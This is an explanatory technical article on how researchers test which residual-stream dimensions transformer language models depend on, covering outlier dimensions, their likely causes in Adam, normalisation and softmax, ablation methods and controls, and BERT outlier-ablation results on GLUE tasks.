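# Testing which residual-stream dimensions a language model needs for a task

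## What is a residual-stream dimension, and why might one matter more than another?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Most use an architecture called the transformer, which carries each fragment of text through its layers as a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. Researchers have tried deleting single positions in that list and found that most deletions barely affect the model's performance but, surprisingly, a few make it collapse.

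### How a transformer builds the vector for a token

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table called the embedding. The length of that vector is the model's hidden size, written *d*. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives a hidden size of 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, and 4,608 for the largest model in the family.

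The vector then passes through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma-2-2B). Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

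Here $h_{l-1}$ is the token's vector as it enters layer *l*, $a_l$ is the attention output, and $m_l$ is the MLP output. The MLP takes $h_{l-1} + a_l$ as its input. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A single MLP typically has four times as many internal units, or neurons, as the stream has numbers, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has numbers. It would therefore be surprising if each number held a single, separate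 quantity.

### Dimension, activation, direction

A dimension is one fixed slot in the list, identified by its index. Dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B is the same slot for every token and at every layer. An activation is the number in that slot for one token at one layer. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and 26 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about six million activations.

A direction is any weighted combination of dimensions. Suppose a stream has three dimensions and a token's vector is (2, −1, 4), so the activation of dimension 3 is 4. The amount of the vector along the direction with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. Setting dimension 3 to zero reduces this amount to 1.2 but doesn't eliminate it, because the direction also includes dimension 1. Every dimension is also a direction (dimension 3 has weights (0, 0, 1)), but there are infinitely many directions and only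 *d* dimensions. A model could store "this text is about biology" along a direction that has a small weight on each of the 2,304 dimensions.

### Normalisation

The sublayers rarely work on the raw stream. A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size, and it comes in two common forms. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the *d* numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j x_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2$$

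RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and the added term, and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)},\qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}$$

Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Training sets the gain $\gamma_i$ and the bias $\beta_i$ separately for each dimension, so normalisation can amplify one dimension and shrink another.

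Because RMSNorm divides every dimension by the same number, one large activation shrinks all the other values that the sublayer receives, and removing it makes them larger. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm turns (2, −1, 4) into roughly (0.76, −0.38, 1.51). If the third number were 40 instead of 4, the result would be about (0.09, −0.04, 1.73).

The position of the normalisation step also matters. BERT, Google's 2018 model, uses post-norm, which normalises after the addition and so rescales the stream itself: $h \leftarrow \text{Norm}(h + f(h))$, where *f* is a sublayer. GPT-2 and most later models use pre-norm, which normalises only the copy that goes into each sublayer: $h \leftarrow h + f(\text{Norm}(h))$. In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the stream as it passes through the layers, so a value can build up over many of them. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer.

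### Why no dimension should be special

Nothing in the additions favours one slot over another. Each sublayer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which mixes all *d* numbers, and writes back through another matrix. Apart from a small complication in the normalisation, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match, and the model would compute exactly the same thing. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis, that is, no coordinate system whose axes the model treats differently from arbitrary directions. (The neurons inside an MLP are another matter, since a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.)

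If the axes are arbitrary, a strong signal should lie along some random direction, so no dimension should stand out. Each dimension should carry about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the signal's size, which is 1/48 for Gemma-2-2B.

Tim Dettmers found that certain dimensions in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the reason. In a 200-million-parameter model with a hidden size of 1,280, they counted the dimensions whose activation ever exceeded 6 in absolute value over a batch of 128 sequences. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such dimensions.

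They also wanted a measure that did not hang on a threshold, and chose kurtosis, which gauges how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are:

$$\text{Kurt}(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

One can draw a random direction by taking each coordinate from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so a vector built from random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. Kurtosis rises towards *d* when a single dimension is much larger than the rest. A value well above 3 shows a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out. The real activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, as the argument predicts.

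LayerNorm was the most obvious possible cause of the heavy tails, because it applies a separate gain to each dimension and subtracts the mean. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, and so doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The model performed as well as before, and the tails were if anything heavier. Arithmetic rounding error was another possible cause, since it might help to keep large and small quantities in separate dimensions. But rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than changing the random seed does.

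Their most informative experiment was the last, in which they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every sublayer, so that the sublayers computed in one coordinate system and communicated in another. The stream's kurtosis fell to 3, while the heavy tails remained in the coordinates where the sublayers computed. When they gave each read and write its own rotation, the tails almost disappeared everywhere. So the outliers appear when many layers' weights share one set of axes. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, and they conclude that transformers do not need a privileged basis to work well. But a model that has already developed outlier dimensions might still depend on them.

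### The case against Adam

That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes during training. The plain rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_i$, of the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$.

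Adam's division depends on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). On its first step, Adam divides each number by its own size, so it moves both weights by equal amounts, in proportion to (1, 1). Now rotate the axes so that the same gradient reads (5, 0). Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. Adam's step has changed even though the loss is the same, whereas SGD takes the same step in both cases. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that the only changes of axes that leave Adam's path unaffected are reorderings and flips of sign, because squaring each number separately does not commute with rotation. He also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Adam made them diverge at the first step. His experiments concern attention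 heads and small matrix problems, so they support the mechanism but don't directly test outliers in the stream.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected by elimination that Adam causes the privileged basis, but said they could not prove it. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD and momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence for one very small model, though Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive. They list exactly how Adam lines features up with the axes as an open question.

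In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, varying both the optimiser and the softmax. Softmax makes each attention head's weights over the tokens sum to 1, and some of the models used a modified form that lets a head attend to nothing. They also built an optimiser called OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. In the results below, perplexity measures prediction error (lower is better), and the SGD runs lasted eight times as long as the others.

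| Optimiser | Gain in normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | per dimension (LayerNorm) | ordinary | 263.7 | 26.9 |
| Adam | single | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (squared-gradient average only) | single | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | single | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | single | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | single | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
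| OrthoAdam | single | ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | per dimension (RMSNorm) | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | per dimension (LayerNorm) | modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

With the other two settings fixed, the optimiser accounts for nearly all the difference. But the last three rows are inconsistent with Adam being the only cause. Even without Adam's dependence on the axes, outliers return if the normalisation has a gain for each dimension or if attention uses the ordinary softmax. In separate runs at the same size, OrthoAdam alone cut kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on every token after the first, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first token. The extreme values on the first token, an example of what researchers call massive activations, seem to have a partly separate cause in attention, which helps to explain the softmax result.

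*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports similarly mixed results. Under a variant of Adam, outliers arose in both pre-norm and post-norm models and with every kind of normalisation tested, including one with no trained gains. Removing the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced the outliers, as did using an optimiser that does not scale each weight's update separately. Adam is probably a major cause in ordinary training, and normalisation and attention probably contribute.

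The cause of these outliers affects how widely any finding about single dimensions applies. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained with Muon, an optimiser whose steps do not depend on the axes in this way, together with a single-gain RMSNorm and an extra trained matrix after the embedding. The conference version describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, that has no such outliers. *MUON+* (2026) describes Adam and its variant AdamW as still dominant, but lists the Kimi and GLM models among production systems that use Muon. A model trained with Muon might have no dimensions that stand out in this way.

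### Large and important

Researchers disagree about what the special dimensions do. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the same dimensions are extreme whatever the input, and conjecture that they are meaningless by-products of the optimiser. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) propose instead that extreme dimensions come from specialisation and encode knowledge of particular subjects.

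A residual-stream dimension can be "special" in two ways. Activation salience is how much its values stand out in size, variance or how often they are extreme. Causal importance is how much the model's output or performance changes when someone alters the dimension. Researchers can measure salience from recorded activations, but they have to intervene on the model to measure causal importance. A dimension could have either property without the other.

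## How is the effect of removing a dimension measured?

To find out whether a model needs a dimension, researchers overwrite it while the model is running and compare the results with those of the untouched model. The name for this is ablation, and the basic procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts with known answers.
2. Run the intact model on them and record its score.
3. Run the model again on the same prompts, replacing the activation of dimension *j* with another value, usually zero.
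4. Subtract the new score from the old one.
5. Restore dimension *j*, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other dimension.
6. Rank the dimensions by how much of the score the model lost.

Roh and colleagues measured the effect of ablating (removing) dimensions in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the version of Gemma-2-2B tuned to follow instructions, and Qwen-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They used prompts from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They drew 100 questions per subject, ran the ablations on 50 and recorded activation sizes on the other 50. They measured the accuracy drop, which is the intact model's accuracy minus its accuracy after ablation, in percentage points. A model that goes from 30 right answers out of 50 to 25 has an accuracy drop of 10 points.

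The recipe leaves several choices open, and two researchers who "remove dimension 334" may do quite different things to the model.

### What to put in the slot

Removing a dimension means replacing its activation with another value rather than deleting it, because every matrix in the model takes a vector of length *d*. In the table, $h_j(x)$ is the activation of dimension *j* on input *x*, at a given layer and token.

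| Method | Replacement for $h_j(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[h_j(x')]$, the average over many inputs |
| Resample ablation | $h_j(x')$, the value from a randomly chosen input |
| Counterfactual ablation | $h_j(\pi(x))$, the value from a matched prompt $\pi(x)$ that lacks the relevant information |
| Optimal ablation | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}(M(x; h_j = a), M(x))]$, the constant that least changes the model's output |

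Suppose a dimension takes the values 90, 100 and 110 on three prompts. Zero ablation changes it by about 100 each time, while mean ablation changes it by at most 10. Mean ablation removes only the variation between prompts, whereas zero ablation also removes the part they share.

Resampling keeps the activation in its normal range but gives the model information from the wrong prompt. It also disturbs the model more than mean ablation does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026), a study of image-recognition models, points out that the change is typically about √2 times as large, because it is the difference between two varying values rather than between one value and the average.

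Counterfactual ablation needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant fact. These pairs are easy to make from a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where one can swap the names, but much harder to make from biology exam questions.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information the model was using, and it can "spoof" the later layers, either by giving them false information or by producing a combination of values that never came up in training. No constant carries information about the input, so optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least harm, which is the one that spoofs least. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2-small, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP caused only 11% of the loss that zero ablation did, so most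 of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero rather than the deleted information. These results are for whole components, but zeroing a single dimension could cause the same problem if its usual value is far from zero.

If the replacement is random, drawing it adds noise to the measurement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup components in transformers, handles this by drawing one replacement per attention head and using it in both conditions it compares.

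The choice of replacement value matters even more when researchers do the reverse, keeping a few components and replacing everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the important components with zero, mean or resampled values gave results within seven points of each other. When only those components were kept, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

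### Which layers to change

Each layer adds to the stream, so zeroing a dimension after one layer removes only what has built up so far. Suppose each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers adds 10 to dimension *j*, for a total of 260. Zeroing *j* after layer 13 removes 130, but the remaining layers still add another 130 if their contributions don't depend on *j*. The final matrix then receives half the normal value.

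Later layers can also make up for the loss without restoring the dimension. Researchers call it self-repair, or the Hydra effect, when later components partly restore the output after an earlier one is ablated. A small accuracy drop may therefore mean that later layers compensated for the loss, even though the model normally uses the dimension.

Roh and colleagues zeroed dimension *j* at every layer, which stops it from building up again but doesn't prevent self-repair through other dimensions. The removal is also slightly incomplete if the researcher zeroes only the output of the whole layer, because that layer's MLP still receives whatever attention has just written to dimension *j*.

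The experiments left the input embedding unchanged to isolate the model's internal processing. However, only layer 1 receives the embedding intact. The embedding is part of the sum that leaves layer 1, so zeroing the dimension in that sum also removes the embedding's value.

Zeroing a dimension at every layer also does not separate two ways the dimension may affect the output. Later layers may use it, or the final matrix may use it directly to score the possible next tokens. Zeroing it only in the last layer's output would isolate the direct effect. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, ranked attention heads and MLPs by their direct contribution to the scores of the answer options, but caution that this ranking misses a component's effects through later layers.

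### Which tokens to change

On a multiple-choice question, the model produces its answer at the last token. Zeroing a dimension only there leaves the earlier tokens intact, so attention can still retrieve information from them. Zeroing it at every token removes it more completely, but also affects the first token, where the most extreme activations tend to be. In one of Roh and colleagues' biology prompts, dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B-IT averages about 2,044 across the layers on the token that opens every prompt, and about 147 on the word "biology". If the model does worse when both activations are zeroed, the loss of either one could be the cause. Repeating the test without zeroing the first token can separate the two effects.

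The first token is also a problem for mean ablation. If the other 99 tokens of a 100-token prompt averaged 100, the mean over all positions would be about 119, which is close to normal for most tokens but far from the first token's value. Li and Subramani (2026) take a separate mean for each position when they test mean ablation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of which components and neurons matter for six tasks.

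### Changing weights instead of activations

A researcher can also remove a dimension by setting its gain and bias in the normalisation step to zero. In a post-norm model such as BERT, the stream is the output of a normalisation, so this sets the dimension to zero for every token. In a pre-norm model, it zeroes only the copy that goes into one sublayer, and the value stays in the stream.

Setting a dimension's gain to zero and setting its activation to zero also affect the other dimensions differently, because normalisation computes its divisor before it applies the gains. Take the earlier example of (2, −1, 40), which RMSNorm turned into about (0.09, −0.04, 1.73). Setting the third gain to zero gives (0.09, −0.04, 0). Setting the third activation to zero also shrinks the divisor, so the result is (1.55, −0.77, 0), with the first two values about 18 times larger.

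In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing attention and MLP weights in Gemma-3-1B-IT with their matrix's average had nearly the same effect as setting them to zero, because the average is close to zero. This result may not apply to activations.

### How to measure the damage

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. It is easy to understand, but it changes only when the model's top answer changes. Other measures use the probabilities themselves. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p(\text{correct})$, where $p(\text{correct})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer or next token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy. KL divergence compares the intact model's probabilities *p* with the ablated model's probabilities *q*:

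$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The intact model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and ablation moves these to 0.51 and 0.49. The KL divergence is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.51}+0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.49}\approx 0.0975-0.0812\approx 0.016 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) If the first answer is correct, the measures compare as follows:

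| Measure | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.016 |

Accuracy doesn't change when the model loses most of its lead, and it can also exaggerate a small change. A further move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) turns a right answer into a wrong one, although its KL divergence is 0.0008 nats, about a twentieth of the first move's.

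If the second answer is correct, the original move from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.51, 0.49) lowers the cross-entropy from 0.92 to 0.71, so the ablation seems to have helped. The KL divergence is still 0.016, because it measures how much the output changed, regardless of whether the change was for the better.

Kousar and Zia found that several of their interventions lowered accuracy while raising the average log-probability of the correct answer. They therefore also recorded the correct answer's rank among the options, which doesn't change if the model only becomes more or less confident overall.

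Perplexity has no ceiling, so it suits experiments that break the model completely. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model raised perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, that is a rise of about 46 nats per token in cross-entropy. Accuracy, by contrast, levels off near chance, which is 25% with four options. It can fall lower if the scorer accepts only a letter and the broken model no longer writes one. A very low score therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost its knowledge of biology or its ability to answer in the required format.

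The result also depends on whether researchers measure the performance of the model or of a probe, a small classifier that reads a layer's activations. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a search through the 5,376 dimensions of one layer that uses a probe. The search ranks the dimensions, then tries zeroing them one by one, starting with the least important, and leaves a dimension at zero if the probe's accuracy does not fall. Only 107 dimensions remain. These are the dimensions the probe needs, and the model itself might need quite different ones.

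### What to compare the damage with

Almost any interference could hurt a model somewhat, so an accuracy drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. The simplest control is to remove the same number of units at random. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 41%. Zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6%, which is convincing evidence that the selection mattered. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), mean ablation of the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical rule lowered performance by 7.9% on average, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.8%, so most of the drop was unrelated to the selection.

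The same method can pass the random-removal control on one task and fail it on another. When Keng and Sun removed the 20 best components for choosing definitions of medical terms, Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell to chance, whereas random removals reduced it much more gradually. When the task was to recognise whether a word was jargon, targeted and random removals had about equally little effect.

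Zeroing an outlier dimension changes the stream far more than zeroing a random one, so a fair control has to match the size of the change. Kousar and Zia take the change that an ablation makes and either shuffle it across dimensions or flip some of its signs at random. In one of their models, removing the block that mattered most lowered accuracy by 1.13 points. A shuffled change of the same size lowered it by 1.29 points, and a sign-flipped one by 1.35. The damage therefore seems to have come from disturbing a sensitive place in the model rather than from the importance of the block itself.

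As a control for removing a single dimension, one could subtract the same amount from a different dimension or zero another dimension of similar size. Neither works well for the largest outliers. Subtracting 2,000 from a dimension that normally holds 1 or 2 is itself a severe disruption. In another of Kousar and Zia's models, shuffling lowered the score by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by 1.4. There may also be no other dimension of similar size to zero. On high school biology, the largest dimension in Gemma-2-2B-IT has an average magnitude of 115, while the fifth largest has 17.

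A third control is to test other tasks. If removing a "biology dimension" does equal damage to history, it isn't a biology dimension. Li and Subramani define a specificity gap for this. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy drop on task *A* after removing the parts selected for task *B*, and let there be *n* tasks:

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that the parts selected for task *A* matter no more for that task than the parts selected for other tasks. In a related check, Roh and colleagues replaced each dimension with one of equal rank from a randomly chosen subject.

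### Why the questions must be new

The dimension with the largest drop out of 2,304 is likely to owe some of its position to luck. Testing it again on the same questions repeats the luck. Li and Subramani avoid this by selecting components on 1,000 examples per task and measuring the damage on 200 others. Roh and colleagues ranked dimensions by accuracy drop on 50 questions per subject and reported the drops on the same 50, so their largest figures are probably somewhat inflated. (Their ranking by activation size came from the other 50 questions and doesn't have this problem.)

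With 50 questions, each answer is worth two percentage points of accuracy. To judge whether a drop is more than chance, Keng and Sun, like Kousar and Zia, use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result changed. If ablation makes five right answers wrong and three wrong answers right, accuracy drops by 4 points. But if each of those eight changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 73% of the time.

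Testing thousands of dimensions makes a real effect much harder to detect. A 5% threshold could produce up to 115 false alarms among 2,304 useless dimensions. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Removing a dimension would then have to change at least 17 of the 50 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a drop of 34 points. If the researcher instead picks one dimension in advance and tests it on 50 new questions, only six answers have to change this way, a drop of 12 points. Pooling questions across subjects would also help if the same dimension matters in many of those subjects.

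### What an exhaustive search costs

The full procedure requires a separate run for every dimension. For Gemma-2-2B-IT on MMLU, that makes

$$2{,}304 \text{ dimensions}\times 57 \text{ subjects}\times 50 \text{ questions}=6{,}566{,}400 \text{ answers}$$

plus 2,850 from the intact model. Ranking dimensions by activation size needs only the activations from 57 × 50 = 2,850 prompts, since one run records every dimension at once. At 100 prompts per second, the exhaustive search would take about 18 hours and the ranking by size less than half a minute. This is why Roh and colleagues propose a magnitude score, based on the average size of each dimension's activations, as a substitute. But it measures salience, not causal importance.

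Gradients offer another shortcut. The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h_j$ shows how fast a measure of performance $\mathcal{L}$ changes as one nudges an activation. Multiplying it by the size of the intended change gives an estimate of the effect, and for zero ablation that estimate is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx -h_j\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j}$$

A single backward pass provides the gradients for all activations. However, the estimate assumes that performance keeps changing at the same rate as an activation is reduced to zero, and this assumption is least safe for the very large activations that researchers most want to test. Li and Subramani average the gradient at five points between two inputs, because a single gradient can be close to zero even when the activation matters.

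These compute requirements don't include testing combinations of dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.7 million pairs of dimensions, and testing every pair on the same questions would take about 7.6 billion answers. Removing parts of a model one at a time can badly understate their combined effect. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from one model, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. A search that removes one dimension at a time would miss any group whose members can substitute for one another.

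## How much damage does removing one or two dimensions do?

Engineers often shrink a language model by setting many of its weights to zero, and early studies found that BERT and similar models tolerate this well. But Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that zeroing 24 weights, all belonging to one dimension, raised the loss of RoBERTa (Facebook's retrained version of BERT) from 1.99 to 5.23. Doing the same to a random dimension gave an average loss of 2.03.

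### The outlier dimensions of BERT

BERT and its relatives learn by guessing missing words in a sentence, and their loss is the cross-entropy of those guesses. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the normalisation step that ends each layer. A dimension counted as an outlier if its gain and its bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. For RoBERTa they required only two standard deviations, and for BERT-large only a third of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, 308 and 381, met the criteria.

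The experiments disable a dimension by setting its LayerNorm gain and bias to zero in every layer. In a post-norm model like BERT, this zeroes the dimension itself. The table gives the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Intact | One random dimension disabled | Worst outlier disabled | All outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 (2 outliers) |
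| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.87 | 3.21 (2) |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 (2) |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 (3) |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 6.92 (3) |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 (2) |

Removing one outlier dimension raises RoBERTa's perplexity from about 7 to 187, and removing both raises it to about 2,600. (The paper's text reports an almost fourfold rise in loss from removing a single dimension, but its table gives a factor of 2.6 for one dimension and 3.9 for two.) One test sentence praised *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, a masked word and horror. The intact model and a copy with two random dimensions disabled both predicted "action" for the masked word, while the copy with both outliers disabled predicted "dinner".

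The damage seems to depend on removing the same position in every layer, as well as on the size of the weights. In BERT-base, disabling dimension 308 zeroes 24 weights and gives a loss of 3.32. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the 12 largest gains anywhere in the model, along with their biases, the loss was only 2.72. Zeroing the 12 largest biases and their gains gave 3.21, but many of those biases may well belong to dimension 308. With twice as many weights, the two methods gave 2.74 and 3.42, while disabling both outlier dimensions gave 4.53.

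The damage also depends on how many layers lose the dimensions. Disabling both outliers in only the first layer or only the last layer did little harm. Disabling them in the last two layers gave a loss of 2.67, and the loss kept growing as the researchers disabled them in earlier layers too.

Google and Hugging Face distribute different trained copies of BERT-base, and the outliers are in different positions in the two copies, so the numbers 308 and 381 have no significance in themselves.

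Kovaleva and colleagues found sensitive dimensions in other transformers too. Disabling two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In BART, which they tested on summarising news articles, it rose from 3.1 to 4.4. In GPT-2-large, disabling the most sensitive dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. They suggest that the model's greater size protects it. But GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so they had to use a different method, zeroing the weights that each layer's MLP uses to write to the dimension. Attention could still write to it, which may be another reason the damage was small.

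### Two outliers can cost more than the sum of their parts

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further) on one task at a time from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Next, they disabled dimension 308, dimension 381, or both. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, 2022) later repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned copies of BERT for each task.

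The table shows how many points the model lost. Most tasks use accuracy, but STS-B and CoLA use a correlation coefficient, multiplied by 100. The "sum" columns add the loss from removing only dimension 308 to the loss from removing only dimension 381.

| Task | 308 alone | 381 alone | Sum | Both | Sum (five copies) | Both (five copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 23.4 | 4.4 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 53.3 |
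| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2.2 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 26.1 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 2.2 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 1.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 1.0 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 16.5 |
| RTE (like MNLI, but much smaller) | 7.2 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
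| MRPC (paraphrases) | 10.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 | 8.6 | 50.0 | 29.2 |

Disabling two other dimensions chosen at random lowered the score by at most about a point. Disabling one outlier along with a random dimension did no more harm than disabling the outlier alone.

On six of the eight tasks, disabling both outliers lowered the score by more than the sum of the drops from disabling each one alone. The exceptions in both studies were RTE and MRPC. RTE may show a floor effect. The task has two possible answers, and the five copies already scored only about 56% without dimension 381, so their scores had little room to fall. A floor effect could also explain MRPC in the five copies, which fell to about 55%, but it is a less obvious explanation for the original MRPC result, where the model still scored 78.6 without either outlier. MRPC scores also varied so much between copies (a standard deviation of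 16 points with both outliers disabled) that a single result on this task is weak evidence.

Removing two dimensions together can do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, even if the two are unrelated. Suppose the right answer's score is 3 units ahead of the next best, and each removal reduces that lead by 2 units. Removing either dimension leaves the right answer 1 unit ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both puts it 1 unit behind. Cross-entropy loss behaves similarly because it rises slowly while the right answer is well ahead and faster once it falls behind. In BERT-base, removing dimension 308 alone added 1.02 to the loss and removing 381 alone added 0.14, but removing both added 2.23. Alternatively, each dimension may partly compensate when the other is removed. Telling these explanations apart would require the scores behind individual answers.

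Removing several dimensions together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled six dimensions of GPT-2-large at once, its perplexity rose more than 300-fold, so its loss rose by at least 5.7. The most damaging dimension added only 0.2 to the loss when disabled alone, so the six separate effects would total at most 1.2. Puccetti and colleagues found the same pattern in an image-recognition transformer with two outlier dimensions. Removing one lowered accuracy on a 100-category test by 0.2 points, removing the other lowered it by 2.0, and removing both lowered it by 7.6.

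The GLUE results also show that the most important dimension can depend on the task. Removing dimension 308 does far more damage than removing 381 when BERT is guessing missing words and on STS-B, but removing 381 does far more damage on MNLI, CoLA and QQP.

### Fine-tuning can make up for the loss

Disabling the outliers before fine-tuning did much less damage than disabling them afterwards. With both disabled beforehand, BERT lost between 0.7 and 2.9 points on each task. On STS-B, it lost 1.6 points, compared with 44.1 when they were disabled after fine-tuning.

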